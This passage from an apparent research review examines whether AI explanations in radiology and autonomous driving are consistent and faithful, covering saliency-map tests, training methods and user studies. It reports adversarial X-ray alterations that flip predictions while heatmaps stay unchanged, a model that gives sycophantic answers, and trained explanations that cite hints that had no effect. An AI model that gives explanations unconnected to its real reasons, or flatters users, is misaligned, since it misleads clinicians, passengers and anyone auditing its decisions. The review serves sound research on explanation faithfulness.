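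Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied the same kinds of test to bone X-rays in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024), and again no method passed them all. But heatmaps don't always change with retraining. Outside medicine, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports high agreement among Grad-CAM maps from ten retrained copies of each network that judged whether images looked authentic.

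### Altering the scan to mislead the heatmap

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023), Zhang, Chao and colleagues argued that a trustworthy heatmap should change when the model's prediction changes and otherwise stay the same. They trained two networks to detect five findings on chest X-rays, then searched for tiny pixel changes to the X-rays that would break each of these rules for seven heatmap methods.

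To break the first rule, the search moved the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the prediction steady. To break the second, it reversed the prediction while keeping the heatmap steady. The ranges below cover both networks and all seven methods. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient with the finding above one without it, was 0.88 on the original X-rays.

| Aim of the alteration | AUC afterwards | SSIM with the original heatmap | SSIM with the target square |
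|---|---|---|---|
| Move the heatmap, keep the prediction | 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| Reverse the prediction, keep the heatmap | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.88 | – |

An AUC near zero means the model rated almost every healthy patient as more likely to have the disease than the sick ones. In one case, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the heatmaps looked much the same.

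Grad-CAM's arithmetic shows how both failures can happen. If the left and right cells in the earlier example swap values, the score is still 1.2, but the heatmap highlights the other lung. If the right cell instead falls from −0.6 to −3, the score drops from 1.2 to −1.2. The heatmap doesn't change, because Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero.

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results with the prediction-saliency correlation, which compares, across images, how much the prediction changed with how much the heatmap changed. It never exceeded 0.26, where 1 would mean that the two always changed in proportion. Each search deliberately held one of the two quantities nearly constant, so the correlation adds little, and the SSIM and AUC figures are better evidence.

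Two radiologists also tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs. One got 121 right and the other 63. Guessing would give about 135, so 121 is consistent with seeing no difference, but 63 is far too low to be guessing. The second radiologist may have seen a difference but misjudged which image was altered, or may have left some pairs unanswered.

The researchers tried similar alterations on a commercial prototype whose internal workings they couldn't see. Its heatmaps stayed very similar (SSIM above 0.88) while its AUC fell by 8.6%. This is weaker evidence that the heatmaps are faulty, since many of the predictions may barely have changed.

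The study defines robustness in terms of random changes, but its alterations came from a search. This result, like those from the searches for contradictory sentences, shows that a failure can occur but not how often a clinic would encounter it.

### Ordinary noise and a change of hospital

*CAMEO* (2026) added imperceptible random noise to 3,000 photographs of skin conditions and compared the Grad-CAM maps. The average SSIM was 0.758, and 24.8% of the images fell below the study's threshold of 0.7. These maps changed much less than those in the deliberate attacks, although the images and models also differed.

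Noise is only one way in which two scans of the same patient can differ. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) illustrates the effect of a lower radiation dose and a 50-degree rotation on heatmaps of mammograms. A dose change is realistic, but a rotation that large is not a typical positioning error. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* uses six milder changes, including 15% more brightness, slight blur and image compression. Its stability score needs careful reading:

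stability = (average rank correlation between the two maps + 1) ÷ 2

Two unrelated maps have a correlation of 0, so they score 0.5 rather than 0, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

Moving a model to a new hospital changes the patients as well as the equipment, so it is a looser comparison. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and ran them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

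enrichment = share of the heatmap inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that region covers

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, enrichment is 1.6. For DenseNet-121, average enrichment across all findings hardly changed between hospitals. But it fell significantly for five of six individual findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. These drops did not show in the overall average because the hospitals had different mixes of findings.

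The shifts predicted errors poorly. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 flagged were false. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the most confident predictions reduced it to 42.1%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly raised the share of false findings.

### Is the model unstable, or is the heatmap method noisy?

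If adding a little noise to a chest scan moves the heatmap's highlighted region from the left lung to the right, the model may have switched to different evidence, or it may be using the same evidence and the heatmap method may have marked the wrong place.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a test with only one heatmap method can't support a general claim about stability. This is right whether the test finds the heatmaps steady or unsteady.

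Weight randomisation checks whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and compare the new heatmaps with the originals. If they hardly change, the heatmap method is mostly picking up features of the image, such as edges. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* describes passing this test as the minimum requirement for a method to measure the model.

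Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if its heatmaps before and after randomisation differed as much as heatmaps of two unrelated X-rays. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. XRAI, the most repeatable method, failed on both, so some of its repeatability may have come from the X-ray rather than from what the networks had learned. Its maps still depended partly on the model, though, because they located disease less well after randomisation. XRAI passed in the bone X-ray study by Venkatesh and colleagues.

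Passing a randomisation test doesn't prove that a heatmap is accurate. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* goes too far in concluding from a pass that its Grad-CAM maps give reliable insights. Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps also passed, but the peaks of the DenseNet-121 maps fell inside the correct region for only 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

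Comparing methods can help show whether the model or the heatmap method is causing the change. If noise moves the heatmaps from several unrelated methods in the same way, the model is the more likely cause, but if only one heatmap moves, the method that produced it is suspect. The methods need to be unrelated because similar calculations can share the same errors. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a glaucoma study with 20 models, methods of the same type agreed most with each other, while Grad-CAM agreed poorly with the others.

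Disagreement between two methods' heatmaps doesn't prove that one method is wrong. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed parts of breast MRI scans in the order of importance given by each heatmap and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. Grad-CAM and a method called Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for a random order (lower is better). Their heatmaps still looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion.

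The most direct check is to hide the same region in both scans. If covering the left lung lowers the score equally in the original and the noisy copy, the model's reliance on that lung hasn't changed, and any difference between the heatmaps comes from the heatmap method. How the region is hidden affects the test. When Poolpol and colleagues painted regions black instead of removing them from the model's calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished them.

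### Do written findings match the highlighted regions?

A vision-language model can write a finding while a separate method highlights a region, and the two need not agree. Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that match text to chest X-rays in *XBench*. The highlighted regions fitted the named disease reasonably well when it was large and well defined, but much less well when it was small or diffuse.

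Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether such heatmaps mark the regions that drive the answer. They hid each of 256 patches of an X-ray, one at a time, and correlated how far the answer shifted with the model's attention, a common source of heatmaps. They used the same three versions of MedGemma-4B as in their study of consistent but dangerous answers. The correlations were −0.10 for the original, −0.05 with five layers tuned and −0.17 with all layers tuned. On a second dataset, all three were about +0.06.

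These values are small enough to suggest that attention indicates almost nothing about which patches matter. The version tuned in all layers changed its answers least when the researchers reworded the questions, so more consistent answers did not come with more accurate heatmaps. The comparison with radiologists' outlines is weaker evidence against MedGemma than the paper suggests, because the best version placed 21% of its heatmap inside the outlines, the same share as a DenseNet classifier that the researchers used as an example of success.

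Some newer models output a region with each written finding. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) trains a model on findings paired with masks, and discards any detected medical device that the radiologist's report doesn't mention. This links text to regions during training, but 24% of the device findings had no usable mask.

*CheXthought* (2026) tests whether a model's text depends on the part of an X-ray that shows a disease by blacking out that part. The model trained on the CheXthought dataset still reported the finding in only 6% of cases, which suggests that its text depended on the region. The black patch might also have affected the output by making the image look damaged. Blacking out an irrelevant area of the same size would separate the two effects. With no X-ray at all, every model tested still wrote findings every time.

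As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure whether a model's text and highlighted region continue to agree across similar scans. Researchers could take two X-rays of the same patient made minutes apart, run a model that outputs both findings and boxes on each, align the images, and compare the findings and the boxes. If the text names the left lung both times but the box moves from the left lung to the right lung, the text and box in the second output disagree.

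The usual overlap score, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, would need adjusting for box size. Shifting a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by 5 pixels gives a score of 0.90, but the same shift gives 0.33 for a 10-pixel-wide box around a nodule. A fixed threshold would therefore produce the most contradictions for the smallest lesions, even if the model had found the same nodule both times.

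## What makes a model's explanations more consistent?

Researchers have tried adding facts to a model's input, training it on consistent examples, and rewarding it when the parts of its output agree. Most of these methods improved the measure they targeted. But few of the studies compared explanations for similar scenes or scans, so the results seldom show whether a model gives compatible reasons for them.

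### Adding background facts to the input

Many of the contradictions that Jang and colleagues found went against common sense, such as an explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. Their remedy, called KNOW, adds relevant facts to the input in four steps:

1. A program picks out the things mentioned in the fixed part of the input, such as a dirt bike, a desert and the air.
2. It looks up every fact about each one in ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts that their search also used.
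3. It takes ConceptNet's own weight for each fact and divides it by the number of retrieved facts with the same relation. If ten facts have the form "X is a Y" and two have the form "X has Y", a fact of the second kind scores five times as high as an equally weighted fact of the first.
4. It turns the top fact for each thing into a sentence and appends it to the input.

One fact added for the dirt-bike premise was that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. The language model WT5 then accepted both hypotheses about the rider and gave the same explanation for each.

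The table shows the share of test cases in which the search found a contradiction.

| Model and dataset | Original | With added facts |
|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE, Cos-E | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5, Cos-E | 0.95% | 0.84% |

Accuracy rose slightly in all four cases, and people rated the explanations about as highly as before. The researchers report that the added facts prevented contradictions in 58% of the cases where the search had succeeded, and that about 20% of the remaining contradictions were new.

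Those averages can't both hold for WT5 on e-SNLI, which had by far the most contradictions. If a fifth of its remaining contradictions were new, the facts had removed only about 29% of the original ones.

The added facts sometimes helped even when they weren't the most relevant ones. In one case, the most useful fact would have been that a dog is not a bird, but ConceptNet lacks it. The program instead supplied the fact that a dog is not a cat, and the search still failed. Jang and colleagues suggest the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals. But any extra text might also disrupt a search that depends on exact wording. Adding randomly chosen facts would help distinguish between these two explanations.

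For driving and medical imaging, the larger limit is that general facts don't describe a particular image. ConceptNet can supply the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, but not the color of the traffic light ahead.

### Training on consistent examples

In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed the training data instead. They gave GPT-4 a question and its explanation and had it write follow-up questions that the explanation should help to answer. Claude 2 answered these, with instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation. The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B on the results.

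They measured consistency with the precision score from the 2023 simulatability study, which had the same lead author.

| Test | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|
| Related questions, four training datasets | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Related questions, seven unseen datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Reworded questions, seven unseen datasets | 73.7% | 77.1% |

The paper reports an improvement on every dataset for both kinds of follow-up, but its results show consistency falling from 73.9% to 72.3% on reworded questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The drop is small enough to be due to chance.

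Average accuracy rose by two to three percentage points, but accuracy fell by about three or four points on the three of the seven unseen datasets where the model had initially been most accurate. In a separate experiment where Llama 2 generated its own training data, consistency improved by 4.4% in relative terms, but accuracy dropped by 5.4%.

Consistent training data can also be wrong. In the paper's example, the training answer is that penguins can fly, because the original explanation was that all birds can fly.

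Consistency can also improve with almost no change to the explanation. When asked whether one superhero film came out after another, the model gave nearly the same release dates for the two films before and after training. Its consistency on the follow-up questions still rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to those questions changed.

The training raised consistency by about 6% in relative terms on questions the model answered correctly, but by only about 1% on those it got wrong. Inconsistency therefore became a slightly better sign of a wrong answer, though the correlation between consistency and accuracy remained weak, rising from 0.10 to 0.19.

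The models used in this study and in KNOW are now several generations old. A current model may produce fewer common-sense contradictions, so these percentages are poor guides to how much either method would help today.

### Penalising disagreement between paraphrases

A more direct approach penalises a model whenever two wordings of a question lead to different outputs. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* describes this approach for MedGemma-4B. In one case, the model strongly favoured yes for "Is there pleural effusion?" and slightly favoured no for "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions ask about fluid around the same patient's lung.

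The penalty compares the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the original question (p) and the paraphrase (q):

consistency loss = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The loss is about 0.91 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.3 for the other, and zero if it gives 0.9 for both.

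The loss is also zero if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for every question about every patient. When the researchers trained MedGemma with this loss alone, it began answering "yes" to everything within the first pass through the training data, and its accuracy fell to chance.

They prevented this by adding a second loss, which penalises wrong answers:

accuracy loss = −log p(correct answer) − log q(correct answer)

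Suppose a patient has no fluid and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for both wordings. The consistency loss is still zero, but the accuracy loss is about 9.2, compared with only 0.02 for a patient who does have fluid. Answering "yes" for every patient therefore no longer keeps the total loss low.

With equal weight on the two losses, the researchers trained small add-on weights in five layers of the model, using 500 pairs of questions.

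| Test set | Flip rate (answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | 13.6% → 7.8% | 66.4% → 69.4% |

The drop in accuracy on MIMIC-CXR is three questions, so it may be due to chance. The improvement was smaller on PadChest, which comes from a different country and wasn't part of the training data. This suggests that some of the benefit was specific to the training archive.

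The accuracy loss also encourages consistency, because two correct answers to equivalent questions must agree. In preliminary experiments, however, giving the accuracy loss more weight reduced the gain in consistency, so the consistency loss probably has a separate effect.

The researchers chose the five layers because they had found a pattern of activity there that responds to a question's wording. Training earlier layers worked slightly better, reducing the average gap between the model's scores for two wordings by 86% rather than 80%. The layers where researchers find a cause of inconsistency are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train.

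Neither loss requires the model to use the X-ray, so a model trained this way can still give consistent answers that ignore the image, like those found in the earlier medical tests.

The experiment also covered only yes-or-no answers. A similar loss for written explanations would have the same weakness, because a model could satisfy it by writing the same vague sentence for every scan. An accuracy loss could prevent that, but it would require reference explanations, which are much scarcer than yes-or-no labels.

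### Rewarding agreement between a driving model's reason and its path

Driving researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

*Alpamayo-R1* rewards the model when its written reason matches its planned path. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the reason. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The reward is also 0 if the reason is too vague for the program to interpret, so the model can't earn it by writing something that fits any path.

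For a separate reward, another model grades the quality of the reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of Alpamayo R1 with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Reason quality (0–5) | Reason matches path | Path error (ADE) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
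| Reward for reason quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for better explanations made them match its paths less often. It learned to write explanations closer to the references, but its driving didn't change accordingly. Adding a reward for explanations that match the path fixed this and also reduced the path error, so improving consistency had no obvious downside here.

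The increase to 0.85 probably overstates the improvement, because the score appears to use much the same rule as the reward. A model can learn the quirks of a rule as well as the behaviour the rule is meant to encourage.

The matching rule also checks only the manoeuvre, not its cause. If the car stopped, the model would earn the full matching reward whether it gave a red light or a green light as the reason. Only the quality grade could lower the score for a false reason. Neither reward compares the reasons the model gives for two versions of a scene.

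### Checking every step of the reason

Foutter and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole chain from camera image to path. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before it outputs a path. Pinocchio, their critic model, makes five checks:

- whether the image supports the description
- whether the description supports the justification
- whether the justification supports the manoeuvre
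- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

The last check catches a path that technically carries out the manoeuvre but doesn't do what the justification calls for.

The researchers also give a short proof that a planner that fails any of the five checks is unfaithful, though one that passes them all may still be unfaithful. They call a planner faithful if each step depends only on the step before it. The description comes from the image, the justification from the description, and so on down to the path. Each step then carries forward information from the previous one, so a perfect judge would find every pair consistent.

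The reverse doesn't follow, because a planner could pass every check with a matching explanation that had no influence on its path.

The proof that the checks are necessary makes the questionable assumption that a step which depends on the previous one must also agree with it. Suppose a badly trained planner always accelerates when its description mentions a pedestrian. The description causes the acceleration, so the explanation is faithful to a bad decision process, but a sensible judge would fail it. A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that the explanation is unfaithful.

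The researchers trained Pinocchio on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they first compared Gemini's judgments with those of people. Four annotators judged 100 explanations, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Agreement beyond chance was weakest (kappa = 0.52) on whether the description supported the justification, a check on which the annotators also disagreed with each other. Pinocchio reached 87% balanced accuracy on new examples.

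The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with other rewards, including one in which a judge checks the model's reason against an expert's.

| Reward | Path error (ADE) | Overall consistency | Image supports description | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
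| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reasons that predict the final answer | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Similarity to an expert's reason | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs overall, but its path error was about 4% higher than with training for path accuracy alone. Comparing the model's reasons with an expert's did more to keep its descriptions accurate to the image. That accuracy is the most important check for contradictions between similar scenes, because two accurate descriptions of the same scene can't conflict.

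Pinocchio was trained on labels from Gemini, which also graded these results. This gave Pinocchio an advantage over the other rewards, so its lead of about four percentage points over the expert comparison is less secure than its 18-point lead over path accuracy.

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the reason changes when it should. They used an image editor to add hazards, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate reason in 18.2% of them and an appropriate path in 31.8%. The reason and path both changed in response to the hazard and matched each other in only 7.6%.

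The corresponding figure for Alpamayo 1.5 was 4.6%, and the researchers describe the difference as a 1.6-fold improvement. With so few scenes, the difference is about five successes versus three, which could easily be chance. The low scores for every model are more informative, although the edited images may have been unlike anything in the models' training data.

### Writing the reason and the path together

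Most language models write from left to right, so a model that has written that it will slow down can't revise that sentence if it then writes a path that speeds up. *dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model instead. The model starts from a template with blanks for the objects, explanation, manoeuvre and path, and fills them in over several passes. On each pass, it can use what it has already filled in anywhere in the template.

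In one published scene, an ordinary left-to-right model wrote "slow down" and then planned a path whose successive points were 1.2, 2.2, 3.4 and 4.7 m apart, so the car would have accelerated. The diffusion model also wrote "slow down", but its path stopped after 1.3 m.

On difficult scenes from Waymo's dataset, the diffusion model's manoeuvre matched its path in 80.1% of cases, compared with 72.8% for a left-to-right model with the same training. All of the gain was in speeding up and slowing down, with almost no difference in steering. The two models had different starting points, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of filling in the text and path together.

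The template reserved five blanks for the steering manoeuvre, and an early version of the model tended to choose a phrase that would fill them. It wrote "right lane change", the longest option, in 43% of cases. The researchers fixed this by adding a marker that lets the model delete unused blanks. Without the marker, the manoeuvre matched the path only 36.4% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also tried disruptive instructions, including one to keep reasoning until there was no room left for a path. Agreement fell from 71.5% to 40.7% for the left-to-right model, but only from 80.1% to 76.6% for the diffusion model, because the template forced it to complete every part. The template makes the output format more reliable, but the test measures agreement within each output and doesn't compare the reasons given under different instructions.

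Generating the explanation and the path together may also make their agreement weaker evidence of faithfulness. If the model can adjust its explanation to suit a path it has already drafted, the two can match because the explanation is a rationalisation. Researchers could test for this by editing the explanation partway through generation and checking whether the path changes to match.

### Matching explanations to what drove the answer

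In *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tried to tie explanations more closely to the model's decisions. They hid words in a question to rank them by how much they affected the answer, ranked the same words by how much they affected the explanation, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the words had the same order of importance for both.

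Researchers generated five explanations for each of about 23,000 answers from two Llama models. On one set of commonsense questions, the correlation for the larger model averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The researchers then trained the models to prefer the best explanation over the worst, and report better agreement even on types of question not in the training data.

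The scores were about the same for right and wrong answers, so a high score doesn't indicate that an answer is correct. A high score also doesn't rule out a contradiction between the answer and the explanation. For example, the word "light" could be the most important one for both, whether the explanation says that the light is red or green.

Hase and Potts used a stricter target in Counterfactual Simulation Training, which rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do if the input changed. In the main version, each question appears once with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and once without it. Another model, the simulator, uses the reasoning from the hinted version to predict the model's answer to the version without the hint.

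If the prediction is wrong, the model being trained gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the hint's influence is clear. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. This method took about two hours to reach a score that took ordinary reinforcement learning more than ten hours.

Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in one dataset where a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%. Its false-alarm rate was then below 3%, so the reward didn't simply teach the model to say that every hint had changed its answer.

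More accurate explanations didn't necessarily mean better decisions. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. After training, the model still gives a sycophantic answer, but it now honestly explains that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it will adjust its answer to match the user's view.

The method also worked only on certain kinds of change. The score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Predictions improved slightly on more general variations of a question, but on two of the four datasets the simulator's guesses without the reasoning improved too, so the answers had become more predictable rather than the reasoning more informative. Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

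### When trained explanations mislead

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a less encouraging result on behaviour they hadn't planted. They trained two Qwen models in two ways, using thousands of automated investigations like the one into the function with inputs called "max" and "min".

One method trained the model to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. This worked well, even on hints absent from the training data. On new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the training probably taught general patterns of behaviour rather than giving the model access to its own internal process.

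The other way was to train the model to write an explanation of its behaviour, including which edits would change that behaviour. The researchers gave these explanations to five simulator models of different strengths. The explanations improved the predictions of the weakest simulators but worsened those of the strongest, which were already good at predicting from the conversation alone. The trained models had learned to write specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

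In tests with planted hints, the smaller Qwen model's trained explanations cited the user's stated opinion as the cause of its answer 84% of the time when that opinion had changed the answer, and 82% of the time when it had made no difference. The model had learned to produce this kind of explanation, but not when it was true. The larger model did better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

This doesn't directly contradict the gains from Counterfactual Simulation Training. Hase and Potts rewarded explanations for leading to correct predictions, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to imitate an investigator's written report. The behaviours Karvonen and colleagues studied were also far more varied. Their results do show that an explanation's score can depend on the reader, and that a weak simulator may reward explanations that would mislead an expert.

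### What the methods optimise

The last column of the table covers tests in which a correct explanation would have to change along with the input.

| Method | What it optimises or changes | Test where the reason should change |
|---|---|---|
| KNOW (Jang and colleagues) | Adds general facts to the input | None |
| Explanation-consistency finetuning (Chen and colleagues) | Follow-up answers that fit an earlier explanation | None; the earlier explanation sets the expected answer |
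| Paraphrase training (*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*) | Equal probabilities for two wordings, plus correct answers | Answers only |
| Matching reward (*Alpamayo-R1*) | A manoeuvre that fits the path | None in the reward experiments |
| Pinocchio (Foutter and colleagues) | Five kinds of agreement within one output | 66 scenes with added hazards |
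| Diffusion model (Ma and colleagues) | A reason and path written together | None; the researchers varied the instructions |
| Preference training (Admoni and colleagues) | The same influential words for the answer and explanation | None in the score, which uses one input at a time |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training (Hase and Potts) | Reasoning that predicts the answer to a changed question | Hints that did and didn't change the answer |
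| Explanation training (Karvonen and colleagues) | Imitation of an investigator's report | Edits that did and didn't change the behaviour |

The two methods with the most thorough tests of this kind used only text. For driving, a developer could train a model on foggy copies of a scene, where its explanation should usually stay compatible with the original, and on copies with the truck it cited erased, where the explanation should change. Training only on the foggy copies could lead the model to write "the road is clear" every time, much as MedGemma learned to answer yes to everything. Adding the copies without the truck would penalise that shortcut, and the developer wouldn't need a reference explanation for every scene because they already know which object is missing.

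## What do contradictory explanations cost in driving and medicine?

A doctor who reads an X-ray with an AI system normally sees only one explanation of it. The doctor has no way of knowing whether the system would have given the opposite reason for a reworded question or a repeat scan, and so has to judge the explanation on its own. The same is true of a passenger who asks once why the car stopped.

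Experiments on single explanations have shown that a fluent one can lead people to accept wrong advice, and that a visibly wrong one can make them distrust good driving. The problem for investigators is supported by argument rather than experiment. If the system would have given a different reason for a nearly identical scene, the recorded reason is weak evidence of why it acted.

### Clinicians who see one explanation

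In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read 80 chest X-rays each. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The suggestion came with a written explanation, a heatmap, both or neither. Participants thought they were using four different AI models, but one classifier made all the suggestions, 70% of which were correct.

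Over all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, because two effects cancelled out. Compared with participants who saw a heatmap, those who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and 6.6 points more accurate when it was right but its explanation was poor. In both situations, the text made them more likely to agree with the suggestion.

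Radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. A wrong suggestion did more harm when its written explanation was mostly accurate. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. Removing every false statement from a model's explanations would remove the contradictions between them, but not this harm.

Participants liked written explanations best, and 78% ranked them first or second of the four options. A hospital that chose a system based on which explanations its doctors preferred could end up with the kind that most increased acceptance of errors.

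Marking regions on an image can also encourage physicians to agree with AI advice quickly. In an experiment published by the Radiological Society of North America, 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was correct for about three-quarters of them. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. With correct advice, 92.8% of diagnoses were right with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also aligned with the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether or not it was correct. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show what either format adds to advice alone.

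In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer, which had little or no explanation.

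Some of that gain came from better advice, since asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's own accuracy from 75% to 80%. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. But that comparison excludes the cases where the formats differed most, and the step-by-step version still did better in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

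The radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when its step-by-step explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it didn't, so the errors apparently did not make them suspicious. They might also have overlooked a reason that contradicted one GPT-4 would have given for a similar scan, although the experiment did not test this.

### Patients and other untrained users

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people with no medical training whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The table gives the percentage-point change in participants' accuracy compared with their accuracy without AI.

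| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the largest improvement overall (7.7 points), but only because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people relied on a less accurate system to the same extent, written explanations would be worse than the bare prediction once the system's accuracy fell below about 58%. This calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, though most patients would consider the missed melanoma worse.

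GPT-4V, a vision-language model, wrote the explanations and had to justify whatever the classifier predicted. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included features that weren't there, and more often included ones that were unclear or only partly present.

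A system built like this could easily contradict itself. If a slight change in lighting flipped the classifier's prediction, GPT-4V might describe the same mole as symmetrical. The researchers did not test this. A patient who took only one photograph would have no reason to suspect the contradiction.

Medical training seems to help. Xu and colleagues report that in a harder task with 153 primary care physicians, the experienced physicians benefited from the written explanations whether the AI was right or wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the effect of fluent explanations falls sharply with training but doesn't disappear. The doctors and students in the X-ray experiment were less resistant, so the benefit of training probably depends on the task and how well the reader knows it.

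Both lay people and physicians also did worse when they saw wrong advice before making their own judgment rather than after.

### Passengers who can see that the reason is wrong

A passenger can often check a car's explanation by looking at the road. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested what happens when the explanation is visibly wrong. In the study, 232 people watched short simulated drives from inside an automated car. The driving was good throughout, and only the car's spoken and written explanations changed.

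| Explanation | Example, when the car brakes for a pedestrian | Would rely on the car | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Braking for a pedestrian | 36.5% | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | Braking for a cyclist | 24.3% | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | Merging right because of a cyclist | 16.0% | 2.84 |

Participants lost confidence in the driving even though it was the same. Their confidence fell further when acting on the false description would have caused a crash. In a real car, some of them might have taken over from a system that was handling the situation well.

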